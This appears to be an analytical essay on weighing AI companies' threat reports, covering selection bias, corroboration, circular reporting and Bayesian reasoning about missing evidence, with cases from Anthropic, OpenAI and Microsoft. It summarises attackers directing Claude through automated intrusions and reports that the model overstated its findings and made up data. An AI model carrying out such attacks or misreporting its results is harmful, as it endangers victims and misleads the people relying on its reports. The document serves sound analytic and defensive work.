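Low-skill operations outnumber state operations 50 to 1. Investigators catch a larger share of the low-skill ones, so the ratio among detected cases is 150 to 1. Editors then publish half of the detected state cases but very few of the low-skill ones, so the ratio in the public record is only 6 to 1. Overall, a state operation has a 5% chance of becoming public and a low-skill operation has a 0.6% chance, so the record over-represents state operations by a factor of about eight.

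This record over-represents state operations, so an analyst who assumed that there must be proportionally more of them than we see, because skilled actors hide, would correct it in the wrong direction. If companies published only 6% of the state operations they detected, the two effects would cancel out and the public ratio would match the true one, 50 to 1. Below 6%, the record would under-represent state operations and the analyst would be right.

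An analyst can work out the direction of the bias without knowing the true totals, by comparing the two effects. In the example, low-skill operations are 3 times as likely to be detected, but detected state operations are 25 times as likely to be published, so state operations are over-represented. An analyst who can't put a number on either probability may still have reason to think that one of these differences is much bigger than the other.

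The expected number is an average, and when it is small, the actual count can differ from it a lot. If the 20 state operations are independent of one another, there is about a 36% chance that none becomes public in a given year. The formula also treats all cases within a class as alike. If a class includes both careless and careful operators, its public cases will come mostly from the careless ones, whatever the average detection probability.

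Several organisations may be able to detect the same operation, so the formula uses the chance that at least one of them does. If an AI company would catch 10% of some kind of operation and social media platforms would independently catch 20%, together they would catch 28%, not 30%, because 2% would be caught by both. In practice, organisations often share leads, as Meta and OpenAI did, so their chances of detection aren't independent. Statistical methods that correct for missing cases also have to account for this.

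### Are sophisticated actors harder to detect?

The example assumed that state operations are harder to detect than low-skill ones. Data on how long intruders stay in computer networks before anyone notices them give this some support. In the break-ins that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time before detection was 11 days. It was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware gangs do to get paid. In September 2025, Google's analysts described a suspected Chinese espionage campaign whose intruders had gone unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

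The comparison is rough because it sets a median for many break-ins against an average for one campaign, and includes only intrusions that someone eventually found. It also reflects motive more than skill. Even a technically excellent ransomware gang has to reveal itself to collect a ransom, whereas a spy who is discovered loses access.

A long delay is also different from a low detection probability. Investigators might eventually find most espionage operations but so far have found almost none of this year's. A count made today would then understate recent espionage much more than recent extortion. These delays also apply only to detection on the victim's network, and the company whose AI model the intruder is using may see activity that the victim can't.

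"Sophisticated" misuse usually combines technical skill, secrecy and scale, but not all of these make it harder to detect. Secrecy does so almost by definition. Skill can help an actor avoid mistakes or run a private model, but it may also lead them to make unusual, ambitious requests of a commercial model, which stand out more than a request for a sales email.

Larger operations are generally easier to detect, because each extra person or account is another way they could be exposed. Suppose each of 300 staff has an independent 1% chance of exposing an operation in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That exposure may reveal only part of the operation.

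The Chinese influence effort in OpenAI's February report had money, planning and hundreds of staff. OpenAI learned about the wider effort because one member pasted internal reports into ChatGPT. According to that user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the effort's accounts within the first few days of its campaign against Takaichi. The group behind the consultation emails made simple requests from a handful of accounts and looked much more like an ordinary business. In the Cambodian romance scam, some workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

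OpenAI caught all of these cases, so they can't show how many careful groups it missed. They show that a state's resources don't guarantee secrecy, and that a simple operation isn't always conspicuous. The formula would therefore do better to group actors by what affects their chances of being caught: whether a company monitors the model they use, how many people and accounts they need, and whether the harm is obvious once it happens. A large state agency using a commercial chatbot and a lone expert running a private model are both sophisticated, but their detection probabilities should differ.

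## Weighing a company's threat report

An analyst who can't see a company's logs has to judge its threat report from the text and from anything others have published about the same case. The US intelligence agencies' rules for describing sources apply to company reports with little change.

### A reading procedure

In the first of its nine tradecraft standards, ODNI asks analysts to describe how good and how credible their sources are. The factors to consider include completeness, possible deception, the age of the information, and the source's access, motives and expertise. In the third standard, ODNI asks analysts to separate underlying information from assumptions (suppositions that frame or support an argument) and from judgements (conclusions drawn from information and assumptions). If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should say so and explain what would follow if the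 assumption were wrong.

Under ODNI's companion directive on citation, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), analysts cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. They describe each source's quality in a "source descriptor" and note there if the information is much older than the publication. ODNI also strongly encourages a "source summary statement" on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which ones matter most, and which support or contradict each other. Analysts must keep a copy of anything that may change, such as a web page, usually for at least a year.

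The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends checking the source and the information separately, because an excellent source can pass on third-hand information and a poor one sometimes has something important. An AI company is an excellent source on what its users typed but a weaker one on what happened afterwards inside a victim's network. In the primer's "quality-of-information check", analysts ask whether the information is first-hand, what has changed since it was collected, whether a different kind of source corroborates it, and whether it fits earlier information. They should record their answers and return to them, so that they don't later treat weak judgements as fact.

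Together, these rules suggest six questions to ask about a threat report.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What could the company see? | Its users' requests, a victim's network, or only what others told it |
| How did it choose the cases? | Everything it found, a random sample, or the most striking cases; the dates covered |
| What is observation, assumption or judgement? | Estimates without a method; claims about what would have happened without AI |
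| What technical evidence does it give? | Samples, logs, or traces that others can search for |
| Who else confirms it? | Exactly which claim they confirm, and where they got their information |
| What does the company gain? | The sentences it would most like readers to believe |

The answers can differ from one sentence to the next, so a single grade for the whole report would hide those differences. OpenAI's February 2026 account of the Cambodian romance scam began by describing a network that was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Two pages later, it explained that OpenAI's evidence came mainly from the scammers' own messages about their targets, which the company couldn't verify. A target isn't necessarily a victim, and scammers who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate, so the evidence doesn't establish the number of victims given in the opening.

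### What a company stands to gain or lose

A threat report shows customers and governments that a company looks for abuse and stops it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted the activity in every case. A threat report can also work as advertising, since a model that can do the work of a hacking team is evidently capable. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) recommended AI for cyber defence and mentioned that the company's investigators had used Claude extensively.

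Companies may also hope to influence policy. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta also had a stake in that argument because it released open-weight models.

Embarrassment, legal risk and the danger of tipping off suspects keep some cases from being published and can make published ones vague about victims, dates and failed safeguards. A company protecting an investigation may therefore write much the same report as a company with little evidence. Vagueness leaves readers less to check, but it is weak evidence of bad faith.

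A company's incentives are most useful for deciding which of its claims need more evidence. Anthropic's admission that Claude took part in real intrusions was awkward for the company, which is some reason to believe it. The company also admitted that Claude often overstated its findings during the attacks and sometimes made up data. This makes the model look less skilled, but it also supports the reassuring conclusion that fully autonomous attacks still faced an obstacle.

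In the September report, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Anthropic may have found nothing because the safeguards worked, because attackers had little access to those models, or because its search missed something. To choose between these explanations, a reader would need to know how many people used the models and how Anthropic searched.

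### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's output).

How much Anthropic can see varies between these areas. It may notice an influence operation while the operators are still planning it, before any social media company could. Once the content is online, Anthropic depends on public sources and data from other companies. In hacking cases, it can sometimes watch Claude run commands on a victim's system. But Claude's summary of what it achieved isn't proof, because in the 2025 campaign it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

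Anthropic chose the cases in its report for being notable and novel, so their proportions are limited evidence about misuse overall. It wrote that in a majority of the reported operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly rather than only answering questions. An editor looking for novelty in 2026 would naturally pick such operations, so they could fill most of the report even if they were a small minority of all misuse. Anthropic also reported that the way of working it had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated. One good case per class is enough to support that claim, but it doesn't show how common the practice is within each class.

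The report's dates also need checking. The introduction refers to the past eight months and the cyber section to the past six, although the cyber cases also run from December to August. The discrepancy doesn't affect any single case, but the number of cases per month depends on which period is used.

Some of the report's statements are close to direct observation. For example, a lone French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 political and related targets and got inside at least 14 of them. It helps to count targets and victims separately, because there can be several times as many targets as victims.

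Other statements compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic judged that several campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier, and used the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Some of its cases fit that heading better than others. The Russian espionage group appears to work for a state. A Chinese-speaking group included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. The hacktivist is a better example, but we would need to know what this person could do without AI.

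Anthropic also included findings that support a less dramatic reading, which someone who read only the trend headings would miss. None of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, people still chose the targets, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic concluded that autonomy and harm are separate questions.

Outside confirmation also varies from case to case. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which had independently confirmed the identities of people involved. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one account and then to a French advertising agency, but couldn't confirm which clients had paid for the articles. An analyst could reasonably be much more confident about who ran those sites than about whose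 interests they served.

### Partial corroboration in the Russian espionage case

Anthropic reports that the Russian group, which it calls GTG-20006, broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used their systems to send malware to guests' devices. Microsoft (2026) had described the same method on 31 July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic and Microsoft also both reported theft from cloud email accounts, malware posing as software updates, and a malicious program named after a cloud file-synchronisation service.

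Microsoft can see attacks on its customers' devices and accounts, while Anthropic can see how the group used Claude, so their agreement on the method is valuable. But Microsoft supports some parts of Anthropic's account more strongly than others.

| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | Microsoft's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The group reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi | At least three compromised Wi-Fi companies | Compromised networks in several countries, and detailed analysis of the malware |
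| AI did much of the work | A direct view of the group's use of Claude | A statement that AI supported "a significant portion" of operations; code whose style suggested AI help |
| The group is Midnight Blizzard, which serves Russia's foreign intelligence service | Language, methods and targets, consistent with public reporting | Technical overlaps with the group's earlier operations, and similar victims |
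| It took over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Anthropic's own investigation | No mention |

The reports aren't fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their collaboration during the investigation, so its statement about AI may rest partly on what they told it. Anthropic, in turn, described its attribution as consistent with public reporting, which by then included Microsoft's report. Neither report shows what information each company gave the others, so they may have reached the same conclusion separately or relied on each other.

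A third company, the security firm ReliaQuest, was the first to report part of the hotel activity, on 23 July, and Microsoft credits it. CPO Magazine reported that the similar campaign ReliaQuest described had been linked to APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, and not to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft acknowledged some resemblance to an earlier operation by the military group but still attributed CaptiveCrunch to the foreign intelligence service. ReliaQuest's work is therefore further evidence that the attacks happened, but it makes it less certain which agency was responsible.

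An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a claim is true, and each of two companies' reports has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning the report is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the analyst multiplies the ratios and gets odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the companies shared some of their information, the second report might multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving 6 to 1, or about 86%.

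A source summary statement for the Russian case could be brief:

Anthropic and Microsoft observed this campaign from different positions and agree on the method. They collaborated, so their agreement on AI's role and the group's identity is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Anthropic is the main source on how the group used AI. Reports conflict on which Russian agency was responsible.

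### Do OpenAI and Anthropic disagree?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that threat actors were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. A month later, Anthropic described a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI. Both could be right, since Anthropic's claim was only about advanced attackers.

But the two companies were largely answering different questions. OpenAI was commenting on whether attackers had gained new methods, and Anthropic on how much of the work a person still had to do. An attacker can have an AI agent use old methods. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, which fits OpenAI's description well.

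The companies also described different cases. The Stack notes that the misuse in OpenAI's October report included basic prototypes of software for controlling infected computers, at a low to middling level of maturity. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the campaign Anthropic reported was the most autonomous misuse the company had seen. Two companies' reports can both be accurate when one describes common misuse and the other describes the most extreme case that company has seen.

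Influence operations allow a fairer comparison, because both companies published several cases in 2026. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and concluded that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it reached the most people when state media broadcast it. The companies agree here that distribution matters more than the ability to produce text.

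OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports leave different impressions of misuse as a whole. None of the main case studies in OpenAI's February report is about breaking into a network, while Anthropic's September report opens with a long series of break-ins. The difference may come partly from who uses each company's products and partly from what each company chose to publish.

We could show that the companies really disagree only if both published the same measure for the same period, such as the share of accounts banned for hacking where the model ran commands itself. The periods would need to match because comparing OpenAI in October 2025 with Anthropic in September 2026 would mix differences between the companies with almost a year of change in AI. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is a start, but OpenAI would need to publish a comparable one. For now, the different samples explain the contrast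 well enough.

### The dispute over the November 2025 espionage report

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the campaign described in its November report, then spent ten days mapping it. The company named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that it was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The report's most quoted claim was that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

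Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the operation's speed, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. These are good evidence that software was sending the requests, since nobody could have typed them that fast. But calculating a percentage also requires deciding what to count, and Anthropic's wording varied. The full report attributes 80 to 90% of tactical work to AI but also puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". In a shorter post about the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical human decisions in each hacking campaign.

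Two examples in the full report show how measuring work by time could yield a similar figure. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Even with the shortest time for Claude and the longest for the person, Claude did about 86% of the total working time in both examples.

Both examples leave out the preparation. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software framework that ran the attacks, and that this was the hardest part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building it took 200 hours of human work and the attacks then took 100 hours of AI work and 15 of human work. AI would have done 87% of the work in the attacks but only 32% of the whole project.

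Anthropic corrected its shorter post the day after publication. The original version said "thousands of requests per second", and the corrected one says thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate still supports the argument for automation, because several requests per second is too fast for a person. But the original overstated the speed, perhaps by a factor of hundreds, and anyone who had copied it would have kept the error. ICD 206's rule about saving copies helps an analyst trace changes like this.

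#### The missing technical evidence

Many critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article listed by the University of Melbourne, explains that investigators usually include them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Another researcher, who writes as djnn, complained in The Stack that little of the report could be verified because Anthropic hadn't identified the attackers' tools or explained who was at risk.

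Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That would help those organisations defend themselves, but it gave the public nothing to check. The September 2026 report does include indicators for several of its hacking cases.

Publishing indicators could have helped victims confirm an intrusion, but it wouldn't have shown whether a person or an AI agent had directed it. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity published in October 2025 about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity provided indicators but had to infer the use of AI from the tempo and variety of the campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions. It conceded that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic could see the AI use directly but published less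 that others could test.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the model's output was. The answers would bear on the 80 to 90% figure. An outside examiner could provide many of them with a random sample of the sessions and a written rule for deciding whether AI or a person had done each task. If two examiners applied the rule separately and got similar percentages, the figure would deserve far more trust.

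#### Doubts about autonomy and attribution

Other critics doubted the campaign's importance. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who didn't believe attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else could. Tentler's doubt was reasonable, since ordinary users often found AI agents unreliable. But these attackers had built software for the purpose. Klein also described the operation as "not fully automatic" and said people had to review Claude's findings before it moved on to the next step. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

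Anthropic's description became easier to believe in November 2026, when Google's analysts reported fully automated attacks. Those attacks don't confirm how much automation occurred in September 2025, because AI models improved a great deal in between.

The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic hasn't released. Klein pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and to targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, since they fit many employers in the same time zone and are easy to fake. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suggested they wanted to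 be seen. Alternatively, they may simply have wanted a good tool and accepted the risk.

Other descriptions of the group are more cautious. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, which is a weaker claim than state sponsorship. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic itself wrote of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The change may reflect style more than new doubt, because the report used "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general. An analyst who cites the attribution should give its date and wording.

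Anthropic was well placed to see a group using Claude for extensive, automated hacking, and there is little reason to doubt that this happened. The evidence that intrusions succeeded comes from Anthropic's own checks, and the company named no victims. The published evidence supports the claim that AI did most of the hands-on work during the attacks, but not a figure as precise as 80 to 90%.

### Circular reporting

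In circular reporting, several publications repeat a claim from one source, and the repetitions look like separate confirmations. The campaign Anthropic reported soon appeared in official and reference works. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) restated the company's account, citing Anthropic, in a letter asking the company to testify. The committee's official record of the 17 December hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), lists Anthropic's Logan Graham among the witnesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* describes the campaign with words such as "reportedly" and cites Anthropic's report. MITRE's entry lists the same seven hacking activities as Anthropic's summary, in the same order.

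An analyst could cite all of these sources and still be relying on one original observer. It helps to ask what each author could have known if Anthropic had published nothing. Microsoft could still have seen the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in 2026 on its customers' devices, but the House committee's letter about the 2025 campaign restates what Anthropic published.

Government statements can be hard to test in this way. ICD 206 requires US agencies to remove sourcing information from analytic products before releasing them to the public. If an agency publicly agrees with a company, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the agency has its own evidence or relied on a briefing from the company.

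Details can also change as a story spreads. Anthropic reported about 30 targets worldwide and a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop reported in its opening that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. Lee's article for the security training organisation SANS, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, referred to about 30 American targets. Readers who didn't check the original might mistake these for new findings about a larger attack.

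A claim can also seem more credible because of the institution that publishes it. The withdrawn paper by Siegel and colleagues, which linked about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, came from MIT Sloan and Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk products. A frightening figure could help sell those products, and the university's name made the paper look like disinterested research.

Applying the third tradecraft standard would have exposed the weakness. The researchers observed the number of attacks, but they judged which groups were "AI-enabled" and assumed that all of those groups' attacks were AI attacks. They linked 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks to AI, and one group accounted for 815 of the 2,272. If they had not classed that group as AI-enabled, the share linked to AI would have fallen from 81% to 52%.

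A number stays in the articles and slides that quote it even after its source is withdrawn. An analyst who finds the 80% figure in one of them should look for the original paper before using it, and would then learn that MIT Sloan no longer endorses it.

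## What it means when no incident is reported

Sometimes nobody has reported a case of the kind an analyst is assessing. If such a case would probably have led to a report, the lack of one is a reason to doubt that it happened. The more likely a report would have been, the stronger that reason is. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally.

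### Bayes' rule for silence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 20% chance that a group is running a campaign of AI misuse, and a 30% chance that such a campaign would have become public by now. In 1,000 such situations, we would expect 200 campaigns, of which 60 would become public and 140 would not. The other 800 situations would also produce no report, so a campaign would exist in 140 of the 940 situations without a report, or about 15%. If a campaign had a 90% chance of becoming public, 820 situations would produce no report, and a campaign would exist in only 20 of them, or about 2.4%.

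Bayes' rule turns this counting into a formula. The probability that a campaign exists and nobody reports it equals P(campaign) × P(silence | campaign), where the bar means "given". It also equals P(silence) × P(campaign | silence). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(silence) gives:

P(campaign | silence) = P(campaign) × P(silence | campaign) / P(silence)

The same formula holds for "no campaign". Dividing one by the other removes P(silence) and leaves a rule about odds:

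odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | campaign) / P(silence | no campaign)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4. A 30% chance of the campaign becoming public gives a ratio of 0.7, so the odds fall to 0.7 to 4, which is the same 15%. If the campaign had no chance of becoming public, the ratio would be 1 and the lack of reports would not change the odds. Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, considers the opposite extreme. Because people have explored most of the world's land, Downey estimates a 99% chance that they would have found unicorns if unicorns existed. Finding none is then 100-to-1 evidence against unicorns.

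The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" makes sense only if it means that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence. He uses fishing to illustrate an observation selection effect, in which the way people collect evidence limits what they can find. A net with a wide mesh catches no small fish, whether or not the lake contains any. AI companies' threat reports similarly miss misuse on privately run models, so a lack of reported cases is about equally likely whether or not such misuse is occurring (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

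The saying is also a fair warning when nobody has good grounds for choosing between 30% and 90%. Two careful analysts may then draw quite different conclusions from the same lack of reported incidents, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

These calculations assume that nobody publishes false reports. Suppose instead that a false report would appear 10% of the time when there is no campaign. If a real campaign has a 30% chance of being reported, the absence of a report would lower the 20% estimate to about 16% instead of 15%. False reports make a much larger difference when a report does appear. A single report would raise the estimate to only 43%, rather than to 100%.

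False claims about weapons of mass destruction are a problem because threat actors have reasons to boast. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Bergen (2026) recalls that Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Bergen suggests that officials might have been more sceptical if they had known the history of non-state groups and such weapons.

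### An upper limit when the count is zero

For kinds of misuse that could happen many times, analysts usually use the Poisson distribution to estimate how many cases could exist without any becoming public. It describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If an average of N cases occur in a year and each has a chance p of becoming public, the expected number of public cases is N × p, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. That chance drops to 5% when N × p is about 3, so if no cases become public in a year, the 95% upper limit on N is about 3 divided by p.

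| Chance that each case becomes public | 95% upper limit on true cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |

The 60 in the table is an upper limit on the average number of cases per year, not an estimate of it. If the average were higher than 60, a year with no public cases would happen less than 5% of the time, but an average of zero would fit such a year even better. The limit also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance of fewer than 60 cases, since calculating that chance would require a prior estimate. For a fixed number of cases rather than an average, the limits are slightly lower, at 4 instead of 6 and 58 instead of 60.

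Medical researchers use the same arithmetic for unobserved side effects. If none of n patients had a given reaction, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/n, so for 300 patients the limit is 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of this "rule of three" in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. In the Poisson version, the 3 becomes about 2.3 for a 90% limit and 4.6 for a 99% limit.

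The medical rule assumes that someone examined the n patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary must be rare, but the same result from 10% of residents is much less reassuring.

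An AI company could use the medical version directly. Suppose its investigators reviewed a random sample of 3,000 accounts and found none used for a certain kind of fraud. If they would recognise every such account, the upper limit would be one account in 1,000. If they would recognise only half, it would be one in 500, so if the service had 10 million accounts, as many as 20,000 could be used for that fraud. Readers can't do this calculation from published threat reports, because companies don't choose the cases in them at random.

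### When the chance of publication is uncertain

Analysts rarely know p, the chance that a campaign becomes public, but they can use an average when judging whether a single campaign exists. If p is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the average is 60%, and the lack of a report lowers the estimated chance that the campaign exists from 20% to about 9%.

Averaging the possible chances that a case becomes public gives the wrong 95% upper limit on the number of cases. Suppose every case has the same chance of becoming public, and the analyst thinks this chance is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. The average, 27.5%, would give a limit of about 11 cases. But if the chance is really 5%, then 22% of the time, none of 30 cases would become public. Allowing for both possibilities raises the limit to about 46, which depends mostly on the 5% figure. If the analyst sees at least a 5% chance that cases of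 this kind never become public, there is no 95% upper limit.

Uncertainty about p also affects what an analyst can learn from continued silence. If the campaign with a 20% prior and a 30% chance of becoming public faced that chance afresh every year, five silent years would lower the estimate to 4%. But the 30% might instead be an average, where half of such campaigns face a 60% chance every year and the other half never become public. The first silent year would then have the same effect as before, but after five years the estimate would still be about 11%. Further silence would barely change it, because nearly all the remaining probability would be on campaigns that never become public.

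Cases may also become public together or stay hidden together. If 20 operations each have an independent 20% chance of becoming public, there is only about a 1% chance that none does. If one group runs all 20 and they either all become public or all stay hidden, that chance rises to 80%. Shared tools can link cases like this, and so can a single police request that keeps a whole set of cases out of a company's report. When cases are linked, the analyst should apply the limit to groups instead of operations. If the limit is six groups and each runs ten operations, there could be as many as 60 operations.

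### How missing evidence became evidence of Iraqi weapons

US intelligence agencies made both possible errors about Iraq, twelve years apart. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a sophisticated programme and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

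In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement. It concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of either weapon and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the president, examined how the agencies had gone wrong.

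The commission did not think it unreasonable to start from the idea that Iraq still had hidden weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, had deceived inspectors and could not account for old stocks. Over time, however, analysts began to treat this idea as settled and to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. They then explained missing or contrary evidence as successful deception:

- Iraq said that the aluminium tubes it was buying were for rockets, and the tubes matched ones in rockets it had declared in 1996. Analysts called this a cover story for a nuclear programme.
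- Satellite images from 2001 contradicted an informant, code-named Curveball, who had described mobile biological weapons plants. Analysts put the mismatch down to Iraqi concealment. Curveball had made his story up.
- Several human sources said that Iraq had no such weapons left. Intelligence officers took these statements for disinformation.

The commission concluded that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". Nuclear analysts at the CIA said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

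In terms of Bayes' rule, they gave silence a likelihood ratio above 1, treating it as more likely if Iraq had weapons programmes than if it didn't. If there are no false reports, this can't be right, because silence is certain when there is nothing to report and so can't be more likely when there is something. Missing evidence about Iraq deserved a ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio was probably lower for the years when UN inspectors worked in the country than after they left in 1998, when the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own there reporting on the weapons programmes.

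A lack of reported incidents can still change an analyst's view of what kind of campaign might exist. In an invented example, a careless campaign has a 90% chance of becoming public and a careful one has a 10% chance.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of silence | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Careless campaign | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Careful campaign | 10% | 90% | 10% |

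The chance of any campaign falls from 20% to 11%. If a campaign exists, it's now probably a careful one, but a careful campaign is no more likely than it was at the start. An analyst who remembers only that any remaining campaign must be well hidden may wrongly feel that the threat has grown.

The commission considered the failure partly understandable. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors even when there was nothing incriminating to find, partly because he feared that Iran would learn how weak he was. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew that he had halted the programmes. But in twelve years the agencies had not produced a single analysis of whether he might have destroyed his weapons. Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, a summary of an event on the findings, notes that analysts failed to ask what Iraq would look like without such programmes.

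Analysts also didn't know how much their own side's satellite coverage had grown. The number of images of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, and analysts mistook the extra activity in the images for new activity on the ground. Other judgements rested on earlier ones. Some chemical weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports about biological weapons persuaded them otherwise. The estimate stated levels of confidence without defining them, according to a paper released by ODNI (2024), so readers couldn't easily tell how little evidence supported it.

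### What a claim of concealment should predict

Analysts can't dismiss the possibility of concealment, because some states have hidden large weapons programmes, as Iraq did before 1991. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat organisation employed thousands of researchers on a biological weapons programme, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, described the deception after defecting to the United States in 1992. Spies have also gone unnoticed in computer networks for more than a year.

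Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA handbook on errors of judgement, distinguishes unproven hypotheses, for which nobody has found evidence, from disproved ones, which have positive evidence against them. A well-planned deception should leave little evidence that is easy to find, so Heuer advises against ruling one out just because none has turned up. Unlike the reasoning that failed in Iraq, this advice only keeps the hypothesis on the list and does not treat missing evidence as making it more likely. Heuer also allowed analysts to drop the hypothesis after a systematic search had found nothing.

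Heuer also recommends asking what one should expect to see, or not see, if each hypothesis were true. When expected evidence is missing, the event may not have happened, it may be hard to observe, someone may have hidden it, or nobody may have looked. A claim of concealment should therefore come with at least one prediction that somebody could check. Someone who believes that state hackers avoid detection by running private models might predict that investigators will find signs of AI-driven work on victims' networks, or on servers that hackers leave exposed. Google's analysts found the second kind of evidence in 2026. If investigators had searched many such servers and found nothing, that person should have become less confident.

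Anyone who believes that misuse is being concealed should predict, in writing and before the search, where the concealment is likely to fail. Defectors helped to expose both Biopreparat and Iraq's pre-1991 nuclear programme, but a lone person with a private model has no colleagues who could defect. A claim of concealment with no observable consequences may still be true, but finding nothing gives an analyst no reason to think it more likely.

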